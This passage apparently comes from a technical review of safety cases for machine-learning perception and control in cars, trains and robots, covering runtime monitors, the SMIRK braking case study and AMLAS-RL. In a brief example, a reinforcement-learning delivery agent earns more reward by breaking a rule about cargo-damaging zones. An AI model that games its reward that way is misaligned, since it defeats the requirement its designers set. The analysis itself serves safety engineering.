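Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another but reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems. Only the monitor inside the network did clearly better than chance. The monitor for unfamiliar images caught 20% of the errors, while rejecting 19.1% of images at random would have caught about 19.1%.

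The three together cut the remaining errors almost in half, but mainly because the system acted on fewer images. Among the images they accepted, the error rate was 17.7%, not much below the original 20.2%. However, the test set deliberately included approaches outside the permitted range, where rejecting an image is correct even if the network finds the runway.

Dario and colleagues also tested artificially degraded images. In light fog, the monitor for unfamiliar images rejected 40% of images and caught 37% of errors, slightly worse than chance. Under the heaviest noise, it rejected every image and therefore caught every error.

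In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) built a monitor for a LiDAR object detector used on roads. They trained it on the detector's failures, and it examines summaries of the detector's internal activity over four successive frames. A failure is a frame in which the detector misses at least one road user in a corridor up to 50 metres ahead, and 15.3% of frames were failures. The monitor's AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a single-frame version. The table applies their results to 1,000 frames, of which about 153 are failures.

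| Failures caught (c) | False alarms on good frames | Failures remaining per 1,000 frames | False alarms per 1,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 76 | 203 |
| 80% | 50.2% | 31 | 425 |
| 90% | 64.2% | 15 | 544 |
| 95% | 75.9% | 8 | 643 |

No threshold in the table would suit a car whose fallback is to stop. Yatbaz and colleagues propose the monitor as an additional signal that needs little computation, not as a safety mechanism by itself. They also tested the detector's own confidence score, which is a common choice for a monitor and also needs little computation. It did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.436, probably because frames with a missed object tend to contain many other objects, and the detector assigns very high confidence to at least one of them.

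A version of the monitor predicted failures 1.5 seconds ahead almost as well as failures in the current frame, which is a more encouraging result for the time available. Some of this performance may reflect failures that last for several frames, which the monitor can predict by recognising that the detector is already failing.

### Arguing for a learned monitor

Zimmermann and colleagues got their best results from a monitor that is itself a trained network, so it needs its own safety argument. Bloomfield and colleagues avoid this problem in their example by keeping machine learning out of the guards. They reason that the guards need more assurance than the sensor and that a learned guard may be impossible to verify.

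This choice limits what the guards can detect, since a photocell, for example, can't recognise a faded sign. For subtler changes, Bloomfield and colleagues also discuss a learned measure, in which the network outputs a confidence value with each prediction. During training, developers shift each prediction towards the right answer in proportion to the network's lack of confidence, but they also penalise low confidence. The network therefore does best by reporting low confidence only where it is likely to be wrong. This value is not a probability, so engineers have to find a suitable threshold by testing and repeat the tests after every change to the network.

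AMLAS treats redundancy and recovery as matters for the wider system, so the system's engineers must make the argument for the monitor. If the monitor is learned, they could treat it as a second ML component and take it through the same six stages. Its main requirement might be to catch at least 90% of the signs the detector misses, and its data would have to include many of the detector's failures. The detector's developers can supply those failures, but each retraining of the detector may change which signs it misses and so invalidate the measured value of c. Stage 6 would also require monitoring the monitor itself. SMIRK, a demonstration system that brakes for pedestrians, uses a learned monitor, so its safety case needs an argument for that monitor.

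The engineers also have to consider causes that could make the detector and the monitor fail together. A dirty lens can hide a sign from the detector and make the image look like an ordinary empty road to the monitor. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend different types of input and separate computers for the sensor and its guards. If some dependence remains, the safety case has to justify the amount it assumes and allow for it.

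### Updating confidence during a journey

In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) calculate the probability that a required property holds during operation, whereas a runtime monitor usually outputs only alarm or no alarm. They combine these probabilities, which they call assurance measures, with the arguments from before release in a "dynamic" safety case. According to *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022), the architecture proposed by Asaadi and colleagues has the system use the dynamic safety case to decide whether to take contingency action.

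*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) uses the example of an aircraft that taxis by itself. The aircraft's main safety goals include staying on the runway or taxiway, and a learned component estimates its distance from the centreline. Suppose the limit is 4 metres and the component estimates 2.5. If the component's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the probability that the aircraft is within the limit is 99.9%. If rain increases the standard deviation to 1.5 metres, the probability for the same estimate falls to 84%, and the system might slow the aircraft down.

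The calculation relies on the stated uncertainty, so a network that mistakes the edge marking for the centreline but reports a small uncertainty will produce a falsely high assurance measure. Asaadi and colleagues intend their measures to inform the crew who oversee safety, and leave the assurance of the measures themselves to future work. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) links each measured indicator to the claims, assumptions, requirements and evidence it concerns, so an engineer who sees an indicator worsen can find which parts of the safety case it affects.

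Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, apply a similar idea to a car that parks itself. Its object detector has to help it avoid hitting pedestrians while it is moving. They build the confidence model as follows:

1. They start from a hazard, such as a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and trace its causes with a fault tree.
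2. They turn the causes into measurable conditions, such as light in lux, rain in centimetres per hour and visibility in metres.
3. They join these conditions to the uncertainties about the data and the network in a Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities in which each factor depends on others.
4. During operation, the car enters its current measurements, and the Bayesian network returns an expected level of safety and a measure of how uncertain that figure is.

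A safety case that uses such a score relies on the conditions being right. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used an algorithm to refine the limits of the ODD from simulated drives. In their published example, the rules for speeds above 57 km/h in heavy rain and certain lighting place the car inside its ODD if visibility is below about 2.6 kilometres and outside it if visibility is better. Two other rules contradict each other, because one excludes all speeds above 44 km/h and the other allows speeds above 57 km/h in lighter rain under the same conditions. An engineer could find both problems by reading the rules, so a safety case should include that review before the car relies on them.

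### Safety performance indicators for a fleet

Some failed assumptions show up only in data from many vehicles. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators (SPIs) to detect them. An SPI is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. Lagging SPIs count harm that has already occurred, such as collisions, while leading SPIs count warning signs, such as unexpected activations of a fallback. UL 4600 does not allow developers to rely on lagging SPIs alone.

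Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, set out the argument for why SPIs keep a safety case valid. It has three parts:

- Definition: the indicators cover the safety case well enough, and the leading ones give enough warning.
- Collection and analysis: the company collects violations reliably and finds their causes in time.
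- Response: the company updates the safety case, restricts operation or changes the system. Restrictions range from lower speeds to grounding the fleet.

Ratiu and colleagues then list 11 ways in which this argument could fail. For example, a claim can be false without any indicator crossing its threshold. To detect such weaknesses, they propose "meta-SPIs", which are indicators about the indicators. One triggers when new violations arrive before the team has finished analysing earlier ones of the same kind. Another triggers when an accident happens without a warning from any lower-level indicator, so it reveals the failure of early warning only after the accident. They present the argument as initial work and have not yet validated the meta-SPIs.

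They also treat a violated indicator as proof that its claim is false, which ignores chance. Suppose the claim is that the detector misses at most 1 stop sign in 10,000, and the fleet checks this against a map of known signs. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, a batch of 10,000 signs will contain two or more misses about 26% of the time. Raising the threshold to four misses reduces these false alarms to 2%, but the indicator would then detect a doubling of the miss rate in only 14% of batches. With batches of 100,000 signs, a threshold of 16 misses gives a false alarm about 5% of the time and detects a doubling 84% of the time, but the company has to wait ten times as long for each result.

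## What happened when the patterns were applied

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team built it with Swedish industry partners in a two-year project and used AMLAS to argue that its learned component is safe. The team published the code, the images and the safety case, with all 34 documents that AMLAS prescribes, and believes this is the first complete use of the method by people who did not design it. The published material is detailed enough for readers to recheck the main claims, and some of those claims turn out to be wrong.

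### An emergency brake on an empty road

SMIRK handles only emergency braking for pedestrians, and the human driver does everything else. A radar tracks objects ahead of the car. When a collision is less than four seconds away, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to a neural network that detects pedestrians. If the network finds one, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules discard impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

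Borg and colleagues deliberately chose a narrow operational design domain. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on single-lane country roads through green fields, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead and no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

The SMIRK team's hazard analysis found that SMIRK might miss a pedestrian or brake for something else, which the team calls ghost braking. Missing a pedestrian does more harm, but the driver can still brake, whereas a driver can do nothing about sudden full braking. The team therefore set limits on both kinds of error, as well as on position error and computation speed. It adapted many of these limits from the pedestrian-crossing study by Gauerhof and colleagues and took one threshold, 93% accuracy, from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Trials confirmed that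 SMIRK could reach 93%, but they didn't establish that 93% is strict enough.

### Eight people and five shapes

All the images come from the simulator, whose catalogue contains eight human figures. Each figure went through the same 616 scenarios, crossing the road or walking along it at various speeds, angles and distances. Five plain shapes, such as cones and cubes, served as objects that should not trigger the brakes. Borg and colleagues put each figure and shape into only one data set:

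| Data set | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Casual man, business-casual woman, businessman | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Casual woman, business-casual man | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Businesswoman, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

This split is stricter than a random one, because the team tests the detector only on people who do not appear in its training images. It also means that the 208,884 verification images show just three people, and the results for "males", for example, come from one construction worker.

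Borg and colleagues compared all eight figures with Swedish accident statistics to support the claim of balance. Children make up 12.5% of the collection and 12% of deaths, and the team included more women than the statistics suggested, to reduce possible bias. But the development data contain no children, so the claim is true of the whole collection but not of the images the detector learned from.

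The detector is YOLOv5s, a small YOLO model with about 7.5 million parameters. An autoencoder checks for unfamiliar inputs. This network compresses an image to 1,024 numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs familiar images well, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests an unfamiliar object. If the difference exceeds a set threshold, SMIRK rejects the object and continues to reject it in later images. The team switched the check off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it was unreliable.

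In SMIRK, an alarm from the monitor prevents the car from braking, whereas in most monitoring schemes for automated cars an alarm makes the car slow down or stop. SMIRK's monitor runs only after the detector has reported a pedestrian, so it can reject false detections but can't catch a pedestrian the detector missed.

### What the check did to the construction worker

Engineers from a company that had not developed the network ran the verification tests. The table gives the requirements as the team wrote them, with results for the detector alone and for the detector with the check added.

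| Requirement | Detector alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| At least 93% accuracy within 80 metres | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| At most 7% misses within 50 metres | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 metres | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences within 80 metres | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Neither version of SMIRK meets all four requirements as written. The detector alone produces too many false positives. Adding the check fixes that but raises the share of bad sequences to 2.3%, above the 1% limit. Borg and colleagues nevertheless conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement, because they compare the 2.3% with a limit of 3% in their results table.

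The position requirement caused no difficulty. The largest error was 12.8 centimetres, against a limit of 50.

Results by subgroup show where the extra misses came from. Each figure appears in about 69,300 verification images.

| Subgroup | Misses, detector alone | Misses with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Female (the businesswoman) | 74 | 87 |
| Male (the construction worker) | 54 | 2,600 |
| Children (one child) | 4,126 | 4,329 |
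| Figures touching the edge of the image | 165 | 226 |

Nearly all the misses of the child were beyond 80 metres, where a child covers very few pixels. The misses of the construction worker matter more, because the check added all of them within 50 metres. The three figures went through identical scenarios, so about a third of the images within that distance show the worker. His miss rate there works out at about 8.4%, above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues calculated the equivalent rate only for children, whom they considered the most troublesome group.

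This is probably because his work clothes look unlike anything the three figures in the development data wear. Road workers are also among the people a driver is most likely to find standing in the road.

The check removed 307 false positives within 80 metres and added 2,762 misses. Only about half of the removed false positives would have caused ghost braking. Most of the others were real children whom the detector had found but enclosed in a badly fitting box, so braking for them would have been right. The check could still be justified if drivers reliably brake for pedestrians that SMIRK misses, but the safety case would need an argument that they do.

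### Driving tests and two collisions

To test the whole SMIRK braking system, the team wrote 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with shapes, and ran each one twice, the second time with random changes of up to 10%. SMIRK never braked for a shape. In the 25 original pedestrian scenarios, it began to brake as soon as the radar indicated a collision less than four seconds away, which is all the top-level requirement calls for.

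Two of these scenarios still ended in a collision. In one, a pedestrian started 15 metres from the car, and SMIRK cut the speed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before impact. In the other, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the speed fell only from 16.00 to 15.99 metres per second. The car had about a second before it met the pedestrian, and full braking on a dry road normally cuts speed by around 7 metres per second in that time. Borg and colleagues do not explain why the car slowed so little, and an assessor should ask about it.

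That scenario is also the only one in which somebody comes straight towards the car. The 25 scenarios were selected from 2,430 combinations. They can't include every pair of values, although Borg and colleagues report that they do, because six figures and five walking directions alone make 30 pairs. For example, no scenario has a child or a worker walking straight towards the car.

SMIRK braked for the construction worker in all eight runs of the four scenarios that include him. With a miss rate of 8.4% per image, eight out of eight would happen by chance about half the time.

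### Measurement, review and the simulator

The claims in the SMIRK safety case rest on evidence of different kinds:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The hazard analysis is correct | A workshop of the project partners |
| The ML safety requirements are valid | Workshops and a formal inspection by the partners |
| The data requirements are sufficient | A formal inspection by the partners |
| The data meet them | Automated checks, code reviews and a manual look at a sample |
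| The labels are accurate | The simulator's own record of where each figure is |
| The network meets its requirements | Measurements on 208,884 images |
| The brake works in the car | 76 simulated runs |

Measurements support the claims that are easiest to measure. The evidence that the team was measuring the right things is the partners' own review, in which they missed the conflict between 1% and 3%.

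All of this evidence comes from simulation. The scenery hardly changes apart from moving clouds. All pedestrians return the same radar signal and all non-pedestrian shapes return another, so the tests can't show whether a real radar would track a child as reliably as an adult. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that nearly identical tests can give considerably different results in two simulators. Borg and colleagues state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They expect its requirements to carry over to a system for real vehicles, and the data and deployment stages to change the most.

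SMIRK's lesson about negative examples applies to anyone who trains on synthetic images. A camera on a real road records thousands of things that are not pedestrians without anyone planning it, but a simulator contains only what somebody adds. A cylinder was the only object in the training images for SMIRK's detector apart from people and scenery.

When the team gave the autoencoder the whole image, it showed promise at detecting nightfall or heavy fog but could not tell a cone from a person, because the background outweighed the object. The final version receives only the contents of the detector's box. It is better at rejecting shapes, but the safety case no longer has a monitor for signs that the car has left its ODD.

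The industry partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, so the published material largely omits who contributed what. A certification authority would want those names, partly to confirm that the testers were independent of the developers.

### Pedestrian crossings and railway lines

SMIRK's requirements came largely from a study by Gauerhof and colleagues, which used real footage and could not meet them. The study had gaps in its data, and it also left two of its requirements for the detector untested. One was that the detector should miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame in five, but the team had no software to evaluate this over a video. The other was that it should cope with worn equipment, but nobody had a validated model of how a scratched lens affects an image. The team did measure the effect of obstruction, and found that for pedestrians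 100 to 200 pixels tall, the average miss rate doubled to 16% when between a quarter and three-quarters of the person was hidden, and rose to 26% when more was hidden.

The requirement to detect at 50 metres also needs checking. They say a car at 60 km/h that loses 20 km/h per second needs about 50 metres to stop, but it would stop in three seconds, over 25 metres. Without braking, it would travel 50 metres in that time. The larger figure is safer and leaves 1.5 seconds to react, but the study doesn't mention a reaction time. The distance matters because it determines which images the team has to collect.

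For driverless trains, engineers have not yet agreed how good the detector has to be. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, review systems that watch the track for people and obstacles. European rules allow three ways to set an acceptable risk:

- Follow an accepted code of practice. None exists for safety-critical machine learning. The current railway software standard mentions AI but gives no guidance on certifying it.
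- Estimate the risk explicitly. Published analyses disagree. A German research project, safe.trAIn, settled on a 1% chance of failure each time the system has to detect something.
- Compare with a similar system. Driverless metros run on protected tracks, so they are a poor comparison for a main line.

Engineers can instead compare the system with a human train driver, but the result depends on how they measure the driver's performance. The simple assumption that a driver makes one error per thousand hours leads to demanding targets. But a statistical study of accidents found that drivers can avoid only about 30% of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility, because they have little chance to see the obstacle and react in time. That figure reflects the train's braking distance as well as the driver's eyesight, so engineers cannot convert it directly into a detection rate.

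The 1% target is modest enough to test. Detecting 299 independent obstacles without a miss would support it with 95% confidence, by the same calculation used for stop signs. Few trains ever encounter that many obstacles, so engineers would have to stage most of them.

Thomas and Conrad also explain why code coverage, a routine check on conventional software, is useless for neural networks. Testers normally measure how much of the program their tests have executed, since unexecuted code may hide a fault. But a neural network runs almost the same instructions for every input, so a single random image can produce a high score. As a partial substitute, they recommend dividing the ODD into many small parts and specifying and testing the behaviour in each. They expect these measures to give a learned component only a low level of assurance by itself, so the rest has to come from the design around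 it, for example from a conventional component that checks the network's output or from comparisons with a map.

### Learning from rewards

AMLAS assumes that developers have labelled examples, but some controllers learn without them. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many trials, it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to such agents under the name AMLAS-RL.

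The example is a small delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out. It must avoid an obstacle and should spend no more than 20 time steps in zones that could damage its cargo. The simplest way to teach the agent the last rule is to subtract one point for each step in a zone. But if crossing a zone takes 25 steps and the detour loses 30 points for the extra time, the agent scores higher by breaking the rule.

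Developers can instead treat violations as a separate cost and limit it:

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, cₜ the cost, d the limit, and E the average over many missions. The factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With d = 20, the formula limits the average time in the zones to 20 steps, whereas the original rule applies that limit to every mission. A policy that spends 40 steps in the zones on half its missions and none on the rest satisfies the formula but breaks the rule half the time. The reward and the cost only guide the training, so the safety case still needs tests against the original requirement.

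AMLAS-RL changes two stages in particular. In stage 3, the team produces plans for training, internal testing and verification instead of three fixed data sets, because the agent's actions determine which situations it meets next. The four properties of good data apply mainly to the simulator. It must reproduce the physics (accuracy), cover the operating environment (completeness) and imitate the real sensors (relevance), while the training plan must make the agent visit each kind of situation often enough (balance).

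In stage 2, the step from system requirements to model requirements shrinks, and it shrinks more when the agent controls more of the system. An agent that only steers still needs its own requirements. The delivery vehicle's agent controls everything, so Imrie and colleagues give the system's requirements to the developers unchanged.

That removes a chance to catch mistakes. One of the three requirements is that the vehicle will not collide with the obstacle "with probability of 0.1". This presumably means that collisions may occur on at most 10% of missions, but its literal meaning is that the vehicle avoids the obstacle on one mission in ten. An engineer who had to restate the requirement as a measurable condition would probably have noticed the mistake.

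In *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, Sivakumar (2024) applied the original AMLAS to an agent that other researchers had already trained. The agent drives a Quanser QCar, a scale-model car, through an indoor crossroads without traffic lights, where up to three other cars drive cautiously or aggressively. Sivakumar used only stages 1, 2 and 6, reasoning that the work of stages 3 to 5 was already done.

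The training was finished, but an assessor still needs evidence that it was adequate. Omitting those stages also omits the claims about the simulator, the training and independent verification. In GSN, those claims would at least appear as undeveloped.

In stage 2, Sivakumar supports the claim that the requirements are valid by citing the original developers' results, in which the cars cross without colliding. Those results can help show that the car meets its requirements, but they can't establish that the requirements are the right ones. One requirement accepts a collision at up to 4% of crossings, a figure that isn't derived from the hazard analysis. Showing with 95% confidence that the car meets even this lenient limit would take 74 crossings without a collision, but the safety case describes only four scenarios.

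### Cars that take instructions

A passenger can create a hazard by telling a car to reverse when someone is standing behind it. Yu and colleagues address such hazards with RAISE, a method for vision-language-action systems. It has one pattern for arguing that the system rejects dangerous instructions and another for arguing that it accepts adequate ones. A safety case needs both, because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first claim.

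Their case study is SimLingo, a driving model that works from camera images. They proceed as follows:

1. They list what SimLingo has to do, such as process camera images, reach its destination and reject dangerous instructions.
2. They list nine driving situations, including intersections, lane changes, overtaking and reversing.
3. For each situation, they work out what happens if a function fails, and rate the severity, likelihood and controllability of the result. The serious cases yield safety goals.
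4. They add "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction.
5. They use the results to fill in the two patterns, then look for evidence in SimLingo's documents and outputs.

A conventional hazard analysis does not include step 4, because it considers only what can go wrong. Yu and colleagues need the safe events to define which instructions the car should accept, and they do not rate the risk of these events because they consider them harmless by definition. But refusing a safe instruction can be dangerous. If a passenger sees a child run out and shouts "stop", the hazard is that the car keeps going. Yu and colleagues justify their claim about accepting safe instructions mainly on the grounds that the car must reach its destination without too many penalty points, which is how the simulator scores a drive.

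Yu and colleagues stress that whether an instruction is safe depends heavily on context, but their nine situations are mostly manoeuvres. "Overtaking", for example, covers both an empty road and one with a lorry approaching. To test the two patterns, engineers would need labelled pairs of instructions and scenes, and measured rates of wrong acceptance and wrong refusal. Someone would also have to decide how to handle unclear instructions, such as "take the next one" between two side streets. Yu and colleagues leave these, and deliberately misleading instructions, to future work.

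The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. A context box limits this claim to the CARLA simulator, where other road users behave randomly, and a reader who overlooks the box could think the claim applies to real streets. Random behaviour is also not a cautious assumption, because real drivers react to one another. For example, a lorry driver who expects the car to give way poses a different danger from one who moves at random.

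### When one network sees and drives

The patterns that argue about a component are difficult to apply to SimLingo and the delivery vehicle's agent. Engineers can require a stop-sign detector to output a correct box in 95% of frames, but that requirement can't apply to a network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking, because it outputs no boxes. The remaining requirement is on the car, which must stop at the sign.

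This makes the argument simpler in one respect, because it removes the translation step, where the stop-sign example in AMLAS went wrong. The claim about the component is nearly the same as the claim about the vehicle, but it is also harder to support.

Engineers can test a separate detector by replaying old recordings, but this doesn't work for a network that drives, so they have to repeat all the test drives after every retraining. Only a simulator makes that practical, and the safety case then depends on how closely the simulator resembles the road.

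When a single network performs every step, engineers also can't divide a target among components, so the network has to meet the whole target by itself. The underwater robot's detector, by contrast, could have a lenient target because a sonar would catch most of its errors.

The cause of a failure also becomes harder to find. If a car with a separate detector runs a stop sign, investigators can check whether the detector reported the sign. A monitor can also raise an alarm when a reported sign vanishes from one frame to the next. Neither is possible without the detector's output. SimLingo produces comments on its driving in ordinary language, and a comment that contradicts the action would reveal a fault. Investigators learn much less from a comment that matches the action, because the same model produces both and the comment need not describe what caused the action.

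Developers can restore some of the structure by adding a separate component with a narrower task, much as Thomas and Conrad suggest for trains. An independent emergency brake could stop the car for a pedestrian regardless of what the driving network did, and AMLAS would apply to the brake's detector in the usual way. SMIRK's construction worker shows that such a brake also needs careful checking. The brake would not stop the driving network from turning into the wrong lane. For such hazards, engineers have to argue from the behaviour of the whole loop, as in the holistic pattern of Kaur and colleagues, and that requires a model of everything the cameras might see.

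## Does following a pattern make a safety case trustworthy?

The SMIRK team produced every document that AMLAS prescribes and still reported a failed requirement as met. Completing a pattern therefore doesn't guarantee a trustworthy safety case, and reviewers need to know what it does establish. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) applies the distinction in logic between valid and sound arguments. An argument is valid if its claims fit together, each resting on other claims and eventually on evidence or stated assumptions. It is sound if every step and premise also deserves belief. Software can check validity because validity doesn't depend on what the claims mean. Replacing "stop sign" with "teapot" throughout a valid argument would leave it valid. Judging soundness takes people who understand the system.

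A pattern supplies most of a safety case's validity in advance. How much it adds to soundness is disputed, and some critics doubt that safety cases are a good method.

### Completeness by consensus

Wozniak and colleagues (in the volume by Casimiro and colleagues) do not claim that the set of goals in their pattern is complete. They write that its completeness can't be quantified and can only come from consensus among the people with a stake in safe machine learning. Such a consensus might lead to a standard, as it did with ISO 26262 for hardware and software.

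A reviewer who finds every part of a pattern filled in learns that the team considered everything the pattern's designers considered. The value of this depends on the designers' experience, and most patterns for machine learning are still proposals. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) write in *Safety Cases* that very little reuse of patterns has been reported, especially between organisations, mainly because few people publish their experiences. Without such reports, nobody can correct a pattern that keeps missing the same problem.

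Comparing two patterns is an easy way to look for gaps. For example, Wozniak and colleagues include adversarial examples among their goals for data, while the four data properties in AMLAS do not mention them. Agreement between patterns is weaker evidence that nothing is missing, because their designers read one another's work.

Two reviewers who work separately can also estimate how many gaps they have missed. Suppose the first finds 20 gaps in an argument, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's gaps. If the second reviewer also found half of all the gaps, there are about 30 in total, and the two have found 25 of them. The true number is probably higher, because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious gaps, and neither will notice something the whole field has overlooked.

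### Arguing for safety instead of looking for danger

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson of MIT, who examined their role in regulation in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, summarises the problems she identifies:

- Confirmation bias: a team that sets out to show that its system is safe looks for supporting evidence and tends to ignore the rest.
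- After-the-fact assurance: the team writes the safety case once the design is finished, when it can no longer influence the design and the pressure to conclude that the system is safe is greatest.
- Paperwork: the team treats the document as the goal, and nobody uses it afterwards.

Hawkins, who also led the AMLAS guidance, accepts that all three occur. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further on the first and writes that research has shown it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

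The standard example is a British military Nimrod aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case was full of errors, missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". Both critics and advocates of safety cases cite this review. MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses it to illustrate a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. Hawkins cites Haddon-Cave's conclusion that the aircraft would not have been lost if its makers had prepared the safety case with proper skill and care. Both readings can be right, since a good safety case may reveal a danger that a bad one hides, but we can't tell from a single accident which happens more often.

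Leveson has also written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a bold statement. The higher rates are weak evidence against safety cases, because drilling at sea is dangerous under any system of regulation. Accidents may also be the reason these industries have safety cases. Hawkins lists the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988 among the disasters that led to the demand for them.

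Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, reject the objection about timing where it assumes that teams write safety cases only at the end. They consider confirmation bias a credible risk and concede that the evidence for the benefits of safety cases is poor. The main review of safety cases' effectiveness relied on interviews and published literature, and the literature contained very little systematic testing. They reply that most other safety activities also lack such evidence because their effects are very hard to measure. They think researchers should compare safety cases with alternatives such as detailed prescriptive standards, since money spent on a safety case would probably otherwise go to another safety activity.

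That is a fair reply to somebody who prefers another untested method, but it gives an assessor no reason to trust a particular safety case. Prescriptive standards, the alternative, are also less attractive for neural networks than for pressure vessels, for example, because they have to be based on established practice.

### Putting a number on confidence

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve techniques for calculating confidence in a safety case's top claim from confidence in its parts. Most of the proposals included an example with a plausible answer, but only two included any empirical assessment. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, then varied them to look for implausible results, which they found for nine of the twelve techniques. They concluded that none of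 the techniques should be recommended as a basis for approving a critical system without further validation.

Averaging confidence across hazards, for example, can hide a serious gap. Suppose a safety case covers 20 hazards, and the analyst is completely confident about 19 of them but has no confidence that the car will stop for pedestrians. The average confidence is 95%, even though nobody should drive the car.

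Bloomfield and colleagues avoid this by adding up doubts, where doubt is 1 minus confidence:

doubt in a claim = sum of the doubts in its subclaims + doubt in its sideclaim

The sideclaim is that the listed subclaims are enough to establish the claim above them. In the example, the doubt about pedestrians is 1, so confidence in the top claim falls to zero. The rule is cautious because it holds regardless of how the doubts depend on one another.

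It can also give a higher confidence figure when the argument gets worse. Ten subclaims with 95% confidence each give 50% confidence in the claim above them. If the team deletes five of the ten, the figure rises to 75%. To prevent this, somebody has to increase the doubt in the sideclaim at the same time. For a pattern, that sideclaim is about completeness, which Wozniak and colleagues consider impossible to quantify, so the final number depends on somebody's judgement.

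*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2026) uses elementary probability bounds that allow for different degrees of dependence between subclaims, and shows that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect this method. That answers one objection but doesn't show that the confidence figures match how often such claims turn out to be true. Bloomfield and colleagues propose accepting or rejecting a safety case on its soundness and using the figures mainly to see which parts need more work.

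### Separating risk from confidence

Hawkins traces some of the weakness of safety cases to the habit of mixing two kinds of argument. A risk argument explains how the design prevents each hazard. A confidence argument gives reasons to believe the risk argument, such as the competence of the staff or the quality of a tool. When an author combines them, the reader has trouble finding the risk argument.

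In Hawkins's method, a claim belongs in the risk argument only if it has a direct role in the chain of causes leading to the hazard. An example is "The detector finds stop signs early enough for the car to stop." The claim "The testers were independent of the developers" belongs in a separate confidence argument, because it is a reason to trust the test results and not part of that chain. The link to the test results carries a label, called an "assurance claim point", that refers the reader to the confidence argument. A similar label refers to arguments about operation, so that the people who run the vehicles can find the claims they are responsible for. In 2019, Burton and colleagues proposed confidence arguments for evidence about how well machine learning performs in automated driving.

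The published patterns mix claims about the hazard with claims about the team's diligence. AMLAS includes both the test results and the independence of verification (G5.2). The pattern by Wozniak and colleagues includes both good programming practice (G11.2) and the claim that the model meets its requirement on the car's own hardware (G11.6). A team that sorts these claims before filling them in will see more easily which kind makes up most of its argument.

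The separation makes a weak argument easier to recognise, but somebody still has to look for the weakness. Hawkins therefore has the team search for challenges to each level of the argument before going on to the next.

### Recording doubts

A defeater is a specific reason why part of a safety case may not hold. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three types. A rebutting defeater is a reason the claim may be false, an undermining defeater is a reason the evidence may be unreliable, and an undercutting defeater is a reason the claim may not follow even from good evidence.

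A systematic search for defeaters is central to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for making safety cases more rigorous. Bloomfield and colleagues explain how a team handles them:

1. Anyone with a concern attaches a doubt to a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning. It may be as vague as "I think there's something missing here". Everything that depends on that element, up to the top claim, now counts as unsupported.
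2. Somebody investigates, and either dismisses the doubt or sharpens it into a defeater with its own supporting argument.
3. If that argument holds, the team has to change the safety case and perhaps the system. It may instead accept the flaw as a residual risk, if it can justify that the risk is tolerable.
4. If the team shows that the defeater is false, the original argument stands. The defeater can stay on file to help later reviewers who have the same worry.

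In their example, an electrician argues that an electric light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring all work. These subclaims are true, but a reviewer attacks the sideclaim that they are enough, because the light also has to work next month. A reviewer of a completed pattern can likewise start by questioning the assumption that its branches cover everything that matters.

### Three attacks on one claim

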